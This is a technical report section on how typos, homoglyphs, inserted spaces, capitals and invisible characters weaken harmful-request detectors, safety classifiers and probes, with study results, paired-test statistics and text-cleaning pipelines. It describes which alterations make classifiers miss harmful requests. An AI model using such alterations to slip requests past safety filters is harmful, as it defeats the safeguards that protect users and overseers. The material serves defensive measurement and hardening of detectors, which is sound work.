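These scores don't isolate the effect of typos. In its main text, *SAGE* counts a document as a success only if all three rankings hold at once. An encoder unaffected by typos would still fail if it placed a document with shuffled words too close to the original. A score of 0.011 therefore doesn't mean that an encoder keeps 1.1% of its performance when users mistype.

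The appendix gives a different definition, the average of the three success rates, and the results fit it better. The method in the last row of the table compares strings by their characters, without an encoder. It should almost always rank a lightly misspelled document above a much shorter summary. It should almost never pass the other two comparisons, because adding or removing a "not" changes only a few characters. Passing one comparison of three gives an average of 0.333, which is almost exactly the method's score in all three collections. If it had to pass all three at once, it would score close to zero.

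Under the averaging definition, text-embedding-3-small's score of 0.011, the lowest, means that each of the three rankings holds for at most 3.3% of documents. For at least 96.7% of documents, then, one or more of the superficial edits moved the embedding at least as far from the original as replacing the whole document with its summary did. The higher scores are harder to interpret, since 0.319 could come from passing one comparison nearly always or all three about a third of the time.

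The edits were also much heavier than ordinary typing errors, so a detector would rarely receive such text from a careless typist. Deleting every tenth character damages about half the words, and changing a few common letters affects almost every English word.

### Matching edited claims to known ones

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa et al., 2025) examines more realistic errors. It tests whether encoders can match a social media claim to an existing fact-check after users have reworded or mistyped the claim. This resembles matching a request to known harmful examples, since in both tasks the encoder has to place new text near stored text with the same content.

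Magomere and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite each claim with typos, slang and common abbreviations. They then prompted the same model to check that the fact-check still applied. From the versions that passed, they selected the one with the fewest edits and the one with the most. Three of them also reviewed a sample of 20 typo rewrites and found that every claim the model had accepted was valid.

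The results use mean average precision over the first 20 matches. A claim with one correct fact-check scores 1 if that fact-check is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if it is not among the first 20. The table shows the change in percentage points when the encoders matched about 190 edited tweets (202 in the capital letters column) with 14,231 short fact-checks.

| Method | Fewest typos | Most typos | All capitals |
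|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | −15.2 | −15.0 | 0.0 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −15.8 | −13.9 | −35.4 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −8.2 | −13.6 | 0.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −8.3 | −8.4 | 0.0 |
| sentence-t5-base | −2.9 | −7.1 | −15.8 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

A single claim dropping from first place out of the results lowers the score by about half a point, so differences of that size mean little, but larger ones are informative. Typos hurt all-distilroberta-v1 about as much as they hurt keyword search, which depends on exact words. all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 8.3 points, falling from 0.76 to 0.68.

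The tokenizers of MiniLM and MPNet normalize text by lowercasing it, so a tweet in capitals produces the same tokens as the original and the score does not change. The tokenizer of all-distilroberta-v1 distinguishes "apple" from "Apple", and capitals lower this encoder's score by 35.4 points, more than twice the drop from typos. A detector with such an encoder could miss a harmful request typed in capitals.

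The last two encoders in the table were built from Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, and lost almost nothing. On a second dataset with longer fact-checks, they lost 3.0 and 4.2 points at the highest level of typos, while MiniLM lost 17.6. Magomere and colleagues suggest that these models tolerate typos well because of their size and the social media text in their training data.

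*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in search, encoders built from text-generating models tolerated misspelled queries better than BERT-style encoders, although replacing words with synonyms still caused problems. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust. The average similarity between an encoder's embeddings, which is also the baseline needed to interpret a raw cosine, was the clearest warning sign of sensitivity to surface changes. Training encoders to spread their embeddings more evenly brought no consistent improvement, so this average may be a symptom of the sensitivity rather than a cause.

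Tao and colleagues also tested e5-mistral-7b, another encoder built on Mistral. Its quality, however, decayed faster under random characters ($k = 10.01$) than that of any of the nine smaller encoders. This result may differ from those for real misspellings and slang because such errors are common in the text that large language models are trained on, while random letters in random places are not. The tasks also differed. Until someone tests the same encoders on both kinds of error, a large encoder is a reasonable choice against ordinary typos, but its robustness to arbitrary character changes remains unproven.

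### From these measures to a missed request

These studies measure three different things, none of which can be converted directly into missed detections. A raw cosine between the embeddings of the clean and altered text gives $c$ but not the direction of the shift.

An example's rank depends on how its similarity to the request compares with that of the other examples. Suppose a typo lowers a request's similarity to its closest harmful example from 0.85 to 0.70, and to the next closest from 0.60 to 0.50. The right example still ranks first, so the score on a matching test doesn't change, but a detector with a threshold of 0.75 misses the request. If the similarity to the right example instead falls to 0.80 and another harmful example now scores 0.82, the matching score drops by half a point, but the detector still flags the request.

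Correlation also fails to detect uniform shifts. If noise lowered every similarity by 0.10, the rank correlation on STS-B would not change, but a drop of that size was enough to hide one of the five harmful requests in the first section's invented example. An encoder that keeps 60% of its quality doesn't necessarily miss 40% of requests. The most direct measure for a detector is the flip rate, the share of its decisions that change when inputs are altered. Developers can calculate it by running clean and misspelled versions of their own test requests through the complete detector, with its real reference examples and threshold.

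These results also all describe errors that were not chosen for their effect on the encoder. Tao and colleagues drew characters at random. Magomere and colleagues call their most heavily edited claims the worst case, but they selected them by the number of edits, not by their effect on an encoder. Li and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, but those attacks planted misleading documents in the collection and did not change the query's spelling.

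Averages over random typos are a fair guide to the effect of accidental misspellings. They don't show how far the score could fall when users deliberately look for a spelling that lowers it, because a chosen spelling may come closer than a random typo to the worst case calculated earlier. How close it comes depends on the encoder.

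## What happens to harmful-content classifiers

Some researchers have counted how many of a classifier's verdicts change when the spelling of the prompts changes. In the most detailed count, which is for Polish, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026, *Baszta*) built a safety classifier at the software company Billennium and ran it on 520 prompts before and after six kinds of surface change.

### A Polish classifier under six kinds of change

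The classifier is a BERT-style encoder with 124 million parameters and a small final layer that turns the start marker's vector into five scores, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Górski and colleagues fine-tuned it, training an existing encoder further for this one task. Each score has its own threshold, so every prompt gets five yes-or-no decisions. The classifier is related to the detectors this report covers but isn't one of them, because it doesn't store reference examples or measure similarities.

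For a single category, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} .$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Of the 520 prompts, 505 concern crime, 43 hate, 31 self-harm, 18 sexual content and 4 vulgarity, with some prompts in more than one category.

Macro F1 was 0.496 on the original prompts and averaged 0.405 across the six changes, which flipped 8.7% of the decisions. Rewriting altered text towards ordinary spelling before classification raised the average to 0.473 and reduced the flipped decisions to 3.0%.

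| Kind of change | Macro F1 | Decisions flipped | Macro F1, cleaned | Decisions flipped, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 5.5% | 0.496 | 0.0% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 0.415 | 7.1% | 0.471 | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 10.0% | 0.485 | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.476 | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 2.6% | 0.486 | 2.6% |
| Several changes combined | 0.343 | 12.4% | 0.426 | 7.8% |
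| Average | 0.405 | 8.7% | 0.473 | 3.0% |

The zero in the homoglyph row is expected if cleaning restored the original strings, since identical strings get identical scores. The row for removed accents doesn't change because the cleaning step is designed not to restore them.

The 8.7% is a share of the 2,600 decisions, not of the prompts, and amounts to about 226 flips. These could affect anywhere from 8.7% of the prompts, if they came in groups of five, to 43.5%, if each fell on a different prompt. About 77% of the decisions concern a category that doesn't apply to the prompt, so a flip there adds or removes a false flag rather than losing a detection.

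Small differences in macro F1 mean little here because a single prompt can cause them. Suppose the classifier found two of the four vulgar prompts with no false flags, and a character-level change made it miss one. F1 for vulgarity would fall from 0.67 to 0.40, and macro F1 would fall by 0.053, which is more than the effect of homoglyphs or of removing accents. The flip rates are based on many more decisions, so they rank the changes more reliably.

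Górski and colleagues had also trained the classifier on three of the six changes: homoglyphs, substituted digits and symbols, and removed accents. These flipped 5.1% of decisions on average, compared with 12.3% for the other three. The changes also differ in severity, so training may not explain the whole gap, but the overall average of 8.7% probably understates how often decisions flip under changes that a classifier wasn't trained on. The cleaning step has a similar advantage, as its developers acknowledge, because it reverses changes that they generated themselves.

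HateCheck-PL, a test set from other researchers, supports one of these results. It contains short statements written to test hate-speech detectors. The classifier detected 54% of the hateful statements overall but only 41% of those with inserted spaces.

### Typos near the point where a classifier reads

A typo's position can matter as much as its kind. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studies probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal vectors as input. Its main probe multiplies the vector of the message's last token by learned weights, much like logistic regression on an embedding from an encoder that uses last-token pooling.

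Replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the vector at the mistyped word by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer (cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.56). The measurement included only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so splitting a word into more tokens can't be the cause. About ten tokens later, the effect had fallen to less than 15% of its initial size.

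The probe uses the vector at the prompt's last token. For two unrelated prompts, these vectors were 34.6 degrees apart. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the vector by 4.7 degrees, and a missing space rotated it by 3.4 degrees. Changing the final punctuation mark rotated it by 7.9 degrees in a mild case and 26.4 degrees in a severe one. The larger rotation is about three quarters of the angle between the unrelated prompts.

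To test detection, David and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. They repeatedly trained on four fifths of the texts and tested on the rest. Then they added several common typos near the end of each test message, averaging 3.3 character edits per message.

| Measure | Clean text | With typing slips |
|---|---|---|
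| AUC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The AUC barely changed, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the share of malicious texts missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. David and colleagues reset the threshold for the altered texts to maintain that 1% rate, whereas a service would normally keep its old threshold. The character changes raised the average score of harmless texts slightly and lowered that of malicious ones, so an unchanged threshold would probably produce extra false alarms as well as misses.

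The typos hardly affected the language model's own understanding of the requests. A second language model compared the first model's answers to clean and altered prompts, including some with far more typos. It judged that the first model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs.

Other probes combine the vectors of many tokens. The next table shows the change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, in percentage points, first for typos near the end and then for a typo in every second word.

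| What the probe uses | Slips near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, strongest signals | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A more powerful classifier didn't help at the last token, where a small neural network used in place of the linear probe lost 12.5 points. Averaging over the whole message protected against a cluster of typos but did worst when typos were spread throughout it. A probe can give damaged tokens less influence by using learned weights or selecting the strongest signals.

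By analogy with the probes, last-token encoders should be most sensitive to errors at the end of a request, and encoders with mean pooling should be sensitive to errors throughout it. The analogy is loose for mean pooling, because the averaging probe first passes each token through a network trained for detection.

David and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining the last-token probe on training texts altered with random combinations of slips near the end. Recall on the altered test messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, regaining 8.4 of the 12 lost points, and recall on clean text stayed at about 97.5%. The training slips were largely of the same kinds as the test slips, so the result doesn't show how the probe would handle unfamiliar ones.

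Training the probe to read from a later point worked better. With about 30 tokens of neutral text appended to the message, the probe read at the end of that text, where the typos' effect had faded. Recall was 99.3% on clean text and 98.7% on altered text. Processing the extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request. The same method might also help a detector built on a last-token encoder, but the experiment covered only probes.

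### No direct test of example matching

A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that tests an example-matching detector on pairs of requests that differ only in encoding. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes such a detector and lists detecting paraphrased attacks as one of its advantages. But paraphrases usually consist of ordinary words, so detecting them wouldn't show how the detector handles altered encodings.

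Ahmed and colleagues provide closer evidence with a classifier that uses sentence embeddings. It flagged all 100 encoded harmful prompts, but their system decoded the prompts before computing the embeddings. The result mainly shows that the decoding worked, and it gives no evidence of how the encoder would have represented the encoded text.

As earlier sections explained, a change that normalization undoes can't affect the verdict, and any other change causes a miss only if it moves the score across the threshold. The classifier studies show that changes that survive normalization can flip enough verdicts to matter in practice. Their percentages don't transfer to example matching, so a developer who needs a figure for a matching detector has to measure it. Such a detector could do worse than the Polish classifier, which was trained on altered spellings, because most encoders in matching detectors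 presumably weren't. It could also do better, because its score compares whole texts and may depend less on a few telltale words than a trained classifier does.

### Measuring lost detections

A paired test gives the clearest answer. The developer runs each harmful request through the detector twice, once as written and once altered, and sorts the results into four groups. Suppose the detector catches 850 of 1,000 requests in their original spelling:

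| | Caught when altered | Missed when altered |
|---|---|---|
| Caught as written | 770 | 80 |
| Missed as written | 10 | 140 |

The alteration cost 80 detections and gained 10. With $\ell$ for the lost detections, $g$ for the gained ones and $n$ for the number of requests, the fall in recall and the flip rate are

$$d = \frac{\ell - g}{n} = \frac{80 - 10}{1000} = 7.0\% , \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{\ell + g}{n} = 9.0\% .$$

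Recall drops from 85% to 78%, or 7.0 percentage points. The standard error of this drop is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\ell + g - \frac{(\ell - g)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{90 - 4.9}}{1000} \approx 0.92 \text{ points} ,$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 5.2 to 8.8 points. If alteration had no overall effect on recall, the 90 flips should split roughly in half. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks this, and a split of 80 to 10 is more than seven standard deviations from an even one.

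Pairing makes the estimate more precise because it removes differences between requests from the comparison. Two separate samples of 1,000 requests each, with recalls of 85% and 78%, would give an interval of 3.6 to 10.4 points, nearly twice as wide as the paired interval. Matching the paired test's precision would take about 3.5 times as many requests in each sample.

For measures without a simple formula, such as macro F1, developers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw requests at random with replacement, keep both versions of each request together, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. Górski and colleagues used this method with 2,000 repetitions to compare their classifier with another. If each request has several altered versions, they must all stay together in each draw because they aren't independent evidence.

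If a classifier newly misses 80 harmful requests and newly catches 10, its flip rate is the same as if it had newly missed 45 and newly caught 45, which would leave recall unchanged. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) therefore reports the share of missed harmful requests alongside the flip rate in its tests of how added documents affect safety classifiers. The paper had no correct labels for the safety of a chatbot's answers, so it used a manual review of 150 flips to see which were failures.

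An average flip rate can also hide frequent flips among unsafe texts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often paraphrasing changed the verdicts of six language models that classify unsafe text, and grouped the texts by the model's original score. One version of Meta's LLaMA Guard 3 changed its verdict on 0.25% of the texts it had confidently classified as safe and 50% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe. If 95% of the texts were in the first group and 5% in the second, the overall flip rate would be only 2.7%. The unsafe groups may have been small, since some of the reported percentages match simple fractions such as 5 in 14, but the contrast appeared in all six models.

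#### A fixed false-positive rate

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and changing characters in a request never changes its decision. Górski and colleagues unintentionally produced a classifier close to this when they chose thresholds on the 520 prompts, which include no harmless text. Macro F1 rose to 0.700, but the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime. Choosing new thresholds on a more balanced dataset reduced false positives to 5.5% and gave a score of 0.496, which was the baseline for their spelling tests.

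Developers should therefore choose the threshold on unaltered, harmless requests, for instance at a 1% false-positive rate, and keep it for altered ones, as a live service would. Resetting the threshold for altered text, as David and colleagues did, instead measures how well the detector can still separate harmful from harmless requests. Both results are useful if developers state which one they are reporting.

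Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% precisely also takes many harmless requests. Ten false positives among 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

#### Harmless requests in several languages

The harmless requests need altered versions too, because a spelling change can cause false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a safety model for Russian and English, reports error rates for requests in different letter cases:

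| Requests | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones flagged | F1 for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.889 |
| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% | 0.955 |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% | 0.863 |

Capitals raised the false-alarm rate much more than the miss rate. The original row includes 4,234 harmless requests and the other two rows about 450 each, so the safest comparison of false alarms is between lower case (3.3%) and capitals (17.3%). The unequal numbers also distort F1. Lower case has a higher F1 than the original requests, even though both its error rates are worse, because F1 depends on the number of false alarms, and fewer harmless requests produce fewer of them.

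Besides English, the set of harmless requests should include unaltered text in languages with many accents and in other alphabets, and sentences that mix alphabets for ordinary reasons, such as a Russian name in an English question. If the set is only in English, a detector that treats unusual characters as a sign of harm could look robust while it flags people for writing in their own language. Harmless English requests would also not have revealed the fault that gave "Hokkaidō" and "Éire" the same embedding. Each language needs its own false-positive rate, because English can dominate the average if it makes up a large share of the requests.

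The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text. With the thresholds that flagged 5.5% of safe texts, the Polish classifier flagged 10.2% of the negative examples in one public dataset and 85.5% in another. The examples in the second dataset were social media posts that contained a lot of swearing and that moderators had left online.

### High scores on familiar data

Most published detection rates come from test texts that share their sources with the training texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how much this overlap inflates a classifier's results. Fomin collected about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets and trained probes on four language models. In the usual test, every dataset contributed both training and test texts. In the stricter test, he trained on all but one dataset, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

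| Language model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes' scores on familiar data are almost the same and don't predict which probe will perform best on new data. Results for individual datasets were even less predictable. On one dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

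A likely reason for the gap is that many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless texts, so a probe can predict a text's label by identifying its source. Fomin trained a classifier that identified the source correctly up to 96.6% of the time. He doesn't claim this explains the whole gap, because removing the 14 most suspicious features hardly changed the results. Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

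Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a steeper fall in accuracy. Their probes were at least 98.8% accurate on texts from the datasets they had trained on, but caught only 0% to 43.4% of the harmful requests in two unseen collections. Each probe had trained on just one harmful and one harmless dataset. Fomin's probe, which used the same Llama model but trained on many more datasets, caught 42.8% of one collection and 90.8% of the other. Wang and colleagues' best results with that model were 29.0% and 41.7%. The probes differ in other ways, but variety in the training data seems to help.

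Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A simple method that counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data, so scoring well on that data doesn't require understanding harm. When they replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting sentences. Rewording these sentences removed most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

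Neither Fomin nor Wang and colleagues altered any characters, and Fomin notes that his test doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. Their findings are still relevant to misspellings. A classifier can score 99% on familiar data whether it depends on certain words or on the form of the sentence. If it depends on certain words, misspelling them removes the evidence it uses. If it depends on sentence form, the same misspelling may hardly affect it, but it may fail when an ordinary phrase changes.

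In the Polish study, Górski and colleagues compared three training recipes that scored 0.911, 0.914 and 0.914 on familiar data. On the 520 unfamiliar prompts, with thresholds chosen on a separate part of that set, the order reversed and the recipes scored 0.699, 0.656 and 0.606. The reversal could be chance, because the familiar scores are almost tied and the unfamiliar scores are uncertain (the 95% interval for the first recipe runs from 0.493 to 0.797). Even so, the familiar scores did not help in choosing a recipe.

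The other warning concerns PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark with an adversarially altered version. Górski and colleagues discarded the classifier's results on it after discovering that 899 of the 900 ordinary texts and 765 of the 900 altered ones had been in their training data. The classifier had done equally well on both versions, which would normally count as excellent robustness.

Poor detectors can also look robust because they already miss many malicious texts before any characters change. David and colleagues repeated their typing test on datasets that the last-token probe hadn't trained on, using the seven that contain both malicious and harmless texts. Typing slips reduced average recall at 1% false positives by only 3.5 points, compared with 12.0 on familiar data. But average recall on clean text was just 38.9%, and in one dataset it was 0.5%, so it had little room to fall. On the two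 datasets where the probe still worked well, with clean recalls of 93.5% and 82.4%, the slips reduced recall by 8.1 and 11.2 points.

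## Cleaning the text before it is classified

Cleaning a request means replacing its unusual characters and spellings with ordinary ones before the tokenizer splits it. If this restores the original string exactly, the classifier gives the same result as it would for the original. If the repair is only partial, the result may still differ.

Most tests of individual cleaning steps come from a related task, distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. Detectors for that task respond partly to style, so their accuracy doesn't carry over to detecting harmful requests. But each step changes the text in the same way whichever detector is used.

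### The steps and their order

The first step is usually Unicode normalization to NFC or NFKC, which converts character sequences that Unicode treats as equivalent into a single form. Later steps handle look-alike characters and misspellings.

Next, the software deletes invisible characters such as the zero-width space. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) inserted such characters into English documents and tested nine detectors of AI-written text. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. One detector flagged 98% of the altered human-written documents as AI-written before cleaning and 1% after. Deleting invisible characters can therefore prevent false alarms as well as misses.

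The third step uses a table to replace look-alike letters with the letters they resemble. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek, with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's look-alike data that map to ASCII characters. They tested both on RAID, a large public collection of human-written and AI-written English texts that includes altered versions. Both tables reversed more than 99% of the substituted letters, but the small table changed 2.8% of the unaltered documents and the full table changed 15.3%. The full table also raised the rate of false flags for four of the nine detectors, while the small table did not raise it for any. However, the run with the full table apparently also removed extra spaces. Removing them while using the small table increased false flags for one of those four detectors, so the full table may not explain all four increases.

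The small table had an advantage on RAID because it covers the letters that RAID's alterations use. In a second collection, it reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while the full table reversed 98.0%. A developer who wants something in between could start from a shorter Unicode list, which *Stringalign* (2026) describes as containing characters that are often identical in typefaces with a harmonized design.

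There are two reasons to normalize text before mapping look-alikes. First, the Russian letter "ё" is a Cyrillic "е" with two dots, and a table that lists only the plain letter can't match it until decomposition separates the dots. Second, the two steps conflict over the old long s, as described earlier, and applying Unicode's look-alike data first turns "ſoup" into "foup". Shill and Nandi map look-alikes before applying NFKC, which is safe for the long s because their 47 pairs don't include it.

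Spacing and repetition come fourth. Replacing each run of spaces with one space restored detection to at least 90% of its normal level for all nine detectors. Words typed with spaces between their letters need a different repair, which joins the single letters into words and has to run before the extra spaces are removed. For example, if a double space separates "n i c e" from "d a y", only that double space shows where the first word ends. Reducing it to a single space before joining the letters produces "niceday".

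Shortening each run of a repeated letter to two letters changes "soooon" to "soon" but leaves "niccce" misspelled as "nicce". Shortening runs to one letter would turn the correct "soon" into "son". Invisible characters must be removed before this step, since one between two repeated letters would hide the repetition. Górski and colleagues' cleaning step for their Polish classifier also changes digits that stand for letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged, since shortening repeated characters could otherwise turn "1000" into "100".

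Spelling correction should come last because it looks up whole words and needs ordinary letters and correct word boundaries. It is also the least certain step, because a misspelling can be close to several words. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) counts 26 other dictionary words one letter away from "like". The misspelling "lixe" could stand for "like", "lime", "live" or "lice", and only the surrounding words can show which was meant. A dictionary-based corrector also misses "weak" typed for "week", and may replace an unfamiliar name with a common word.

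### An early pipeline for social media posts

Bhalerao's group, which included three Facebook researchers, wanted to detect posts that ask readers for likes or comments. They sorted the text alterations they found into ten types and wrote two rules that handle five of them. One rule removes spaces or a repeated character inserted between the letters of a word. The other replaces look-alike symbols, or groups of symbols, with the letters they resemble.

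For the remaining types, mostly typing errors, they trained word embeddings that depend on spelling. The method describes each word by its similarity to a few hundred chosen words. For two different words $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{\min(\text{length of } a,\ \text{length of } b)}{L(a, b)} ,$$

where $L$ is the number of single-letter edits that turn one into the other. A word's similarity to itself is twice its length. "Like" therefore scores 8 with itself and 4 with the misspelling "likee", but also 4 with "lime". A small neural network then learns from neighbouring words which spellings have related meanings. The method can still confuse words, and Bhalerao and colleagues expected "probable" and "provable" to get the same spelling description.

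Every word of more than two characters in the test posts was altered. The table gives the AUC of each classifier. FastText is an older method that builds word embeddings from short letter sequences.

| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts | Original posts, cleaned | Altered posts, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.792 | 0.751 |
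| FastText, trained partly on altered posts | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| Spelling-based embeddings | Not reported | Not reported | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The two cleaning rules recovered about three quarters of the performance FastText lost on altered posts, but only a third of what BERT lost, without reducing performance on the original posts. Adding altered posts to the training data helped FastText much less than cleaning did. The spelling-based embeddings had the smallest drop after cleaning, but they did worse on the original posts than FastText did on altered ones.

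### DeBERTa-ConPara and the placement of cleaning

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, studied whether to clean a classifier's training data, the texts it later classifies, or both. Their system detects AI-written text in English and wasn't built for harmful requests. An encoder called DeBERTa-v3-large reads up to 512 tokens and produces 1,024 numbers from the start marker, which a small neural network classifies. The cleaning has five stages:

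1. Map Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and styled characters to the Latin letters they resemble.
2. Replace curly quotes, long dashes and fraction characters with ASCII.
3. Apply NFKD, delete the accents and other combining marks, and recombine what is left with NFC.
4. Delete every character that Unicode classes as a format character, including zero-width characters, direction marks and soft hyphens.
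5. Reduce runs of spaces to one.

According to Mady and colleagues, running the cleaning steps a second time does not change the text. Developers can check this in their own pipelines. Text that keeps changing with each run suggests that the steps are in the wrong order.

The system's training data contained 1.55 million texts, about a third of them from RAID, which includes each text in its original form and in up to eleven altered versions. Cleaning turned the versions with look-alike characters, zero-width spaces or extra spaces back into the originals, so deduplication removed them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%. If all twelve versions were equally common, these three would make up only 25% of the texts, so either the sample contained a larger share of them or cleaning also merged some of the other versions.

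Mady and colleagues then trained one detector on cleaned text and another on raw text, and tested each on raw and cleaned versions of 672,000 texts whose labels neither detector had been trained on. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Training text | Text to classify | All texts | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
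| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Cleaning at inference, when the detector classifies a text, helped both detectors. Almost all of the gain came from look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. But for the detector trained on raw text, cleaning reduced recall by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points in nine of the twelve categories.

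The evidence against cleaning the training data is strong only for a detector that will receive raw text. On raw input, the detector trained on raw text did better than the one trained on cleaned text by 14 points. On cleaned input it led by 2 points, which could be chance, because three training runs of one configuration that differed only in their random starting point varied by almost 11 points on this measure. The detector trained on cleaned text may also have done worse because it had too little training data. Removing duplicates had left it with about a third fewer RAID texts, and it did worse on unaltered text too.

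Mady and colleagues also built detectors with 30 added measures of writing style, and these support the general pattern. Training them on raw text added 7 points even when the input was cleaned. The style measures lowered recall in all four combinations. On poetry, with cleaned text throughout, they lowered it from 87.9% to 38.1%. Training on paraphrases, the idea behind the name "ConPara", did not improve the best version either.

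The benefit of cleaning isn't limited to DeBERTa. Look-alike letters multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 with BERT's tokenizer and by 4.1 with DeBERTa's, and neither tokenizer produced any unknown tokens. Cleaning also raised the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, an existing detector that needs no training for the task, from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alikes.

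Cleaning stored examples for a detector that matches requests against them is less risky than cleaning a classifier's training data. If the detector cleans both the requests and the examples, an altered copy of an example becomes identical to the original, and duplicate examples can't change the highest similarity. If the detector compares requests with the examples' centroid instead, the developer should delete duplicates because each one pulls the average towards itself. The warning about training data still applies if the developer trains a classifier on the embeddings.

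### Two consistency conditions

The reference examples must go through the same cleaning as the requests. If a detector removes accents from requests but stored the embedding of "Zürich" with its accent, it could miss an exact copy of its own example. Developers can run the same code on both and record its version with the stored embeddings, so they know when to recompute them.

When examples come from several sources, inconsistent encoding can prevent two copies of a prompt from matching. This can happen with the Cyrillic letters that Kazakh uses but Russian lacks. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), which presents a set of 5,717 Kazakh prompts for safety tests, applied NFC and standardized spaces and punctuation before removing duplicates.

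The second condition is that the developer knows how the text the detector classifies differs from the text the language model receives, and has checked that the differences are harmless. If only the detector's copy is cleaned, characters that cleaning deletes still reach the model. Even when both receive the same string, their inputs can differ if their tokenizers normalize it differently. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a vocabulary built without normalization can contain two tokens that both look like "é".

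Sending the cleaned text to both the detector and the model would remove most of the differences between what they read, but the model might then answer a question the user didn't ask. A possible compromise is to use two levels of cleaning. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that processes scanned books, stores text after a light cleaning that applies NFC, deletes zero-width spaces and keeps all visible characters. The project uses a heavier version, with NFKC and plain quotation marks, only to find matching passages, and never stores or displays it. A chatbot service could give the lightly cleaned text to both the detector and the model, and use the heavier version only inside the detector. The developer could log what the heavier cleaning changes to find out which differences to test.

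### What cleaning damages

Each cleaning step can also change text that was correct.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | 10² | 102 |
| NFKC | 1½ cups | 11⁄2 cups |
| Deleting accents | schön (German, "beautiful") | schon ("already") |
| Deleting combining marks | мой (Russian, "my", singular) | мои ("my", plural) |
| Deleting combining marks | फूल (Hindi, "flower") | फल ("fruit") |

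The last two rows show that deleting accents can remove other marks too. Unicode puts the short stroke above the Russian "й" and some Hindi vowel signs in the same class of combining marks as the accent in "café". Deleting invisible characters can also erase word boundaries in Khmer, which is written without ordinary spaces between words. Many Khmer texts mark those boundaries with zero-width spaces.

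Mapping Cyrillic letters to Latin ones does the most widespread damage, because several of the most common Russian letters have Latin look-alikes. Shill and Nandi's small table changes five of the six letters in "хорошо" ("well"), producing "xopoшo". Cleaning the reference examples the same way would keep exact copies matching, but it wouldn't help detect a request that expresses the same idea in other Russian words, because the encoder never learned what "xopoшo" means.

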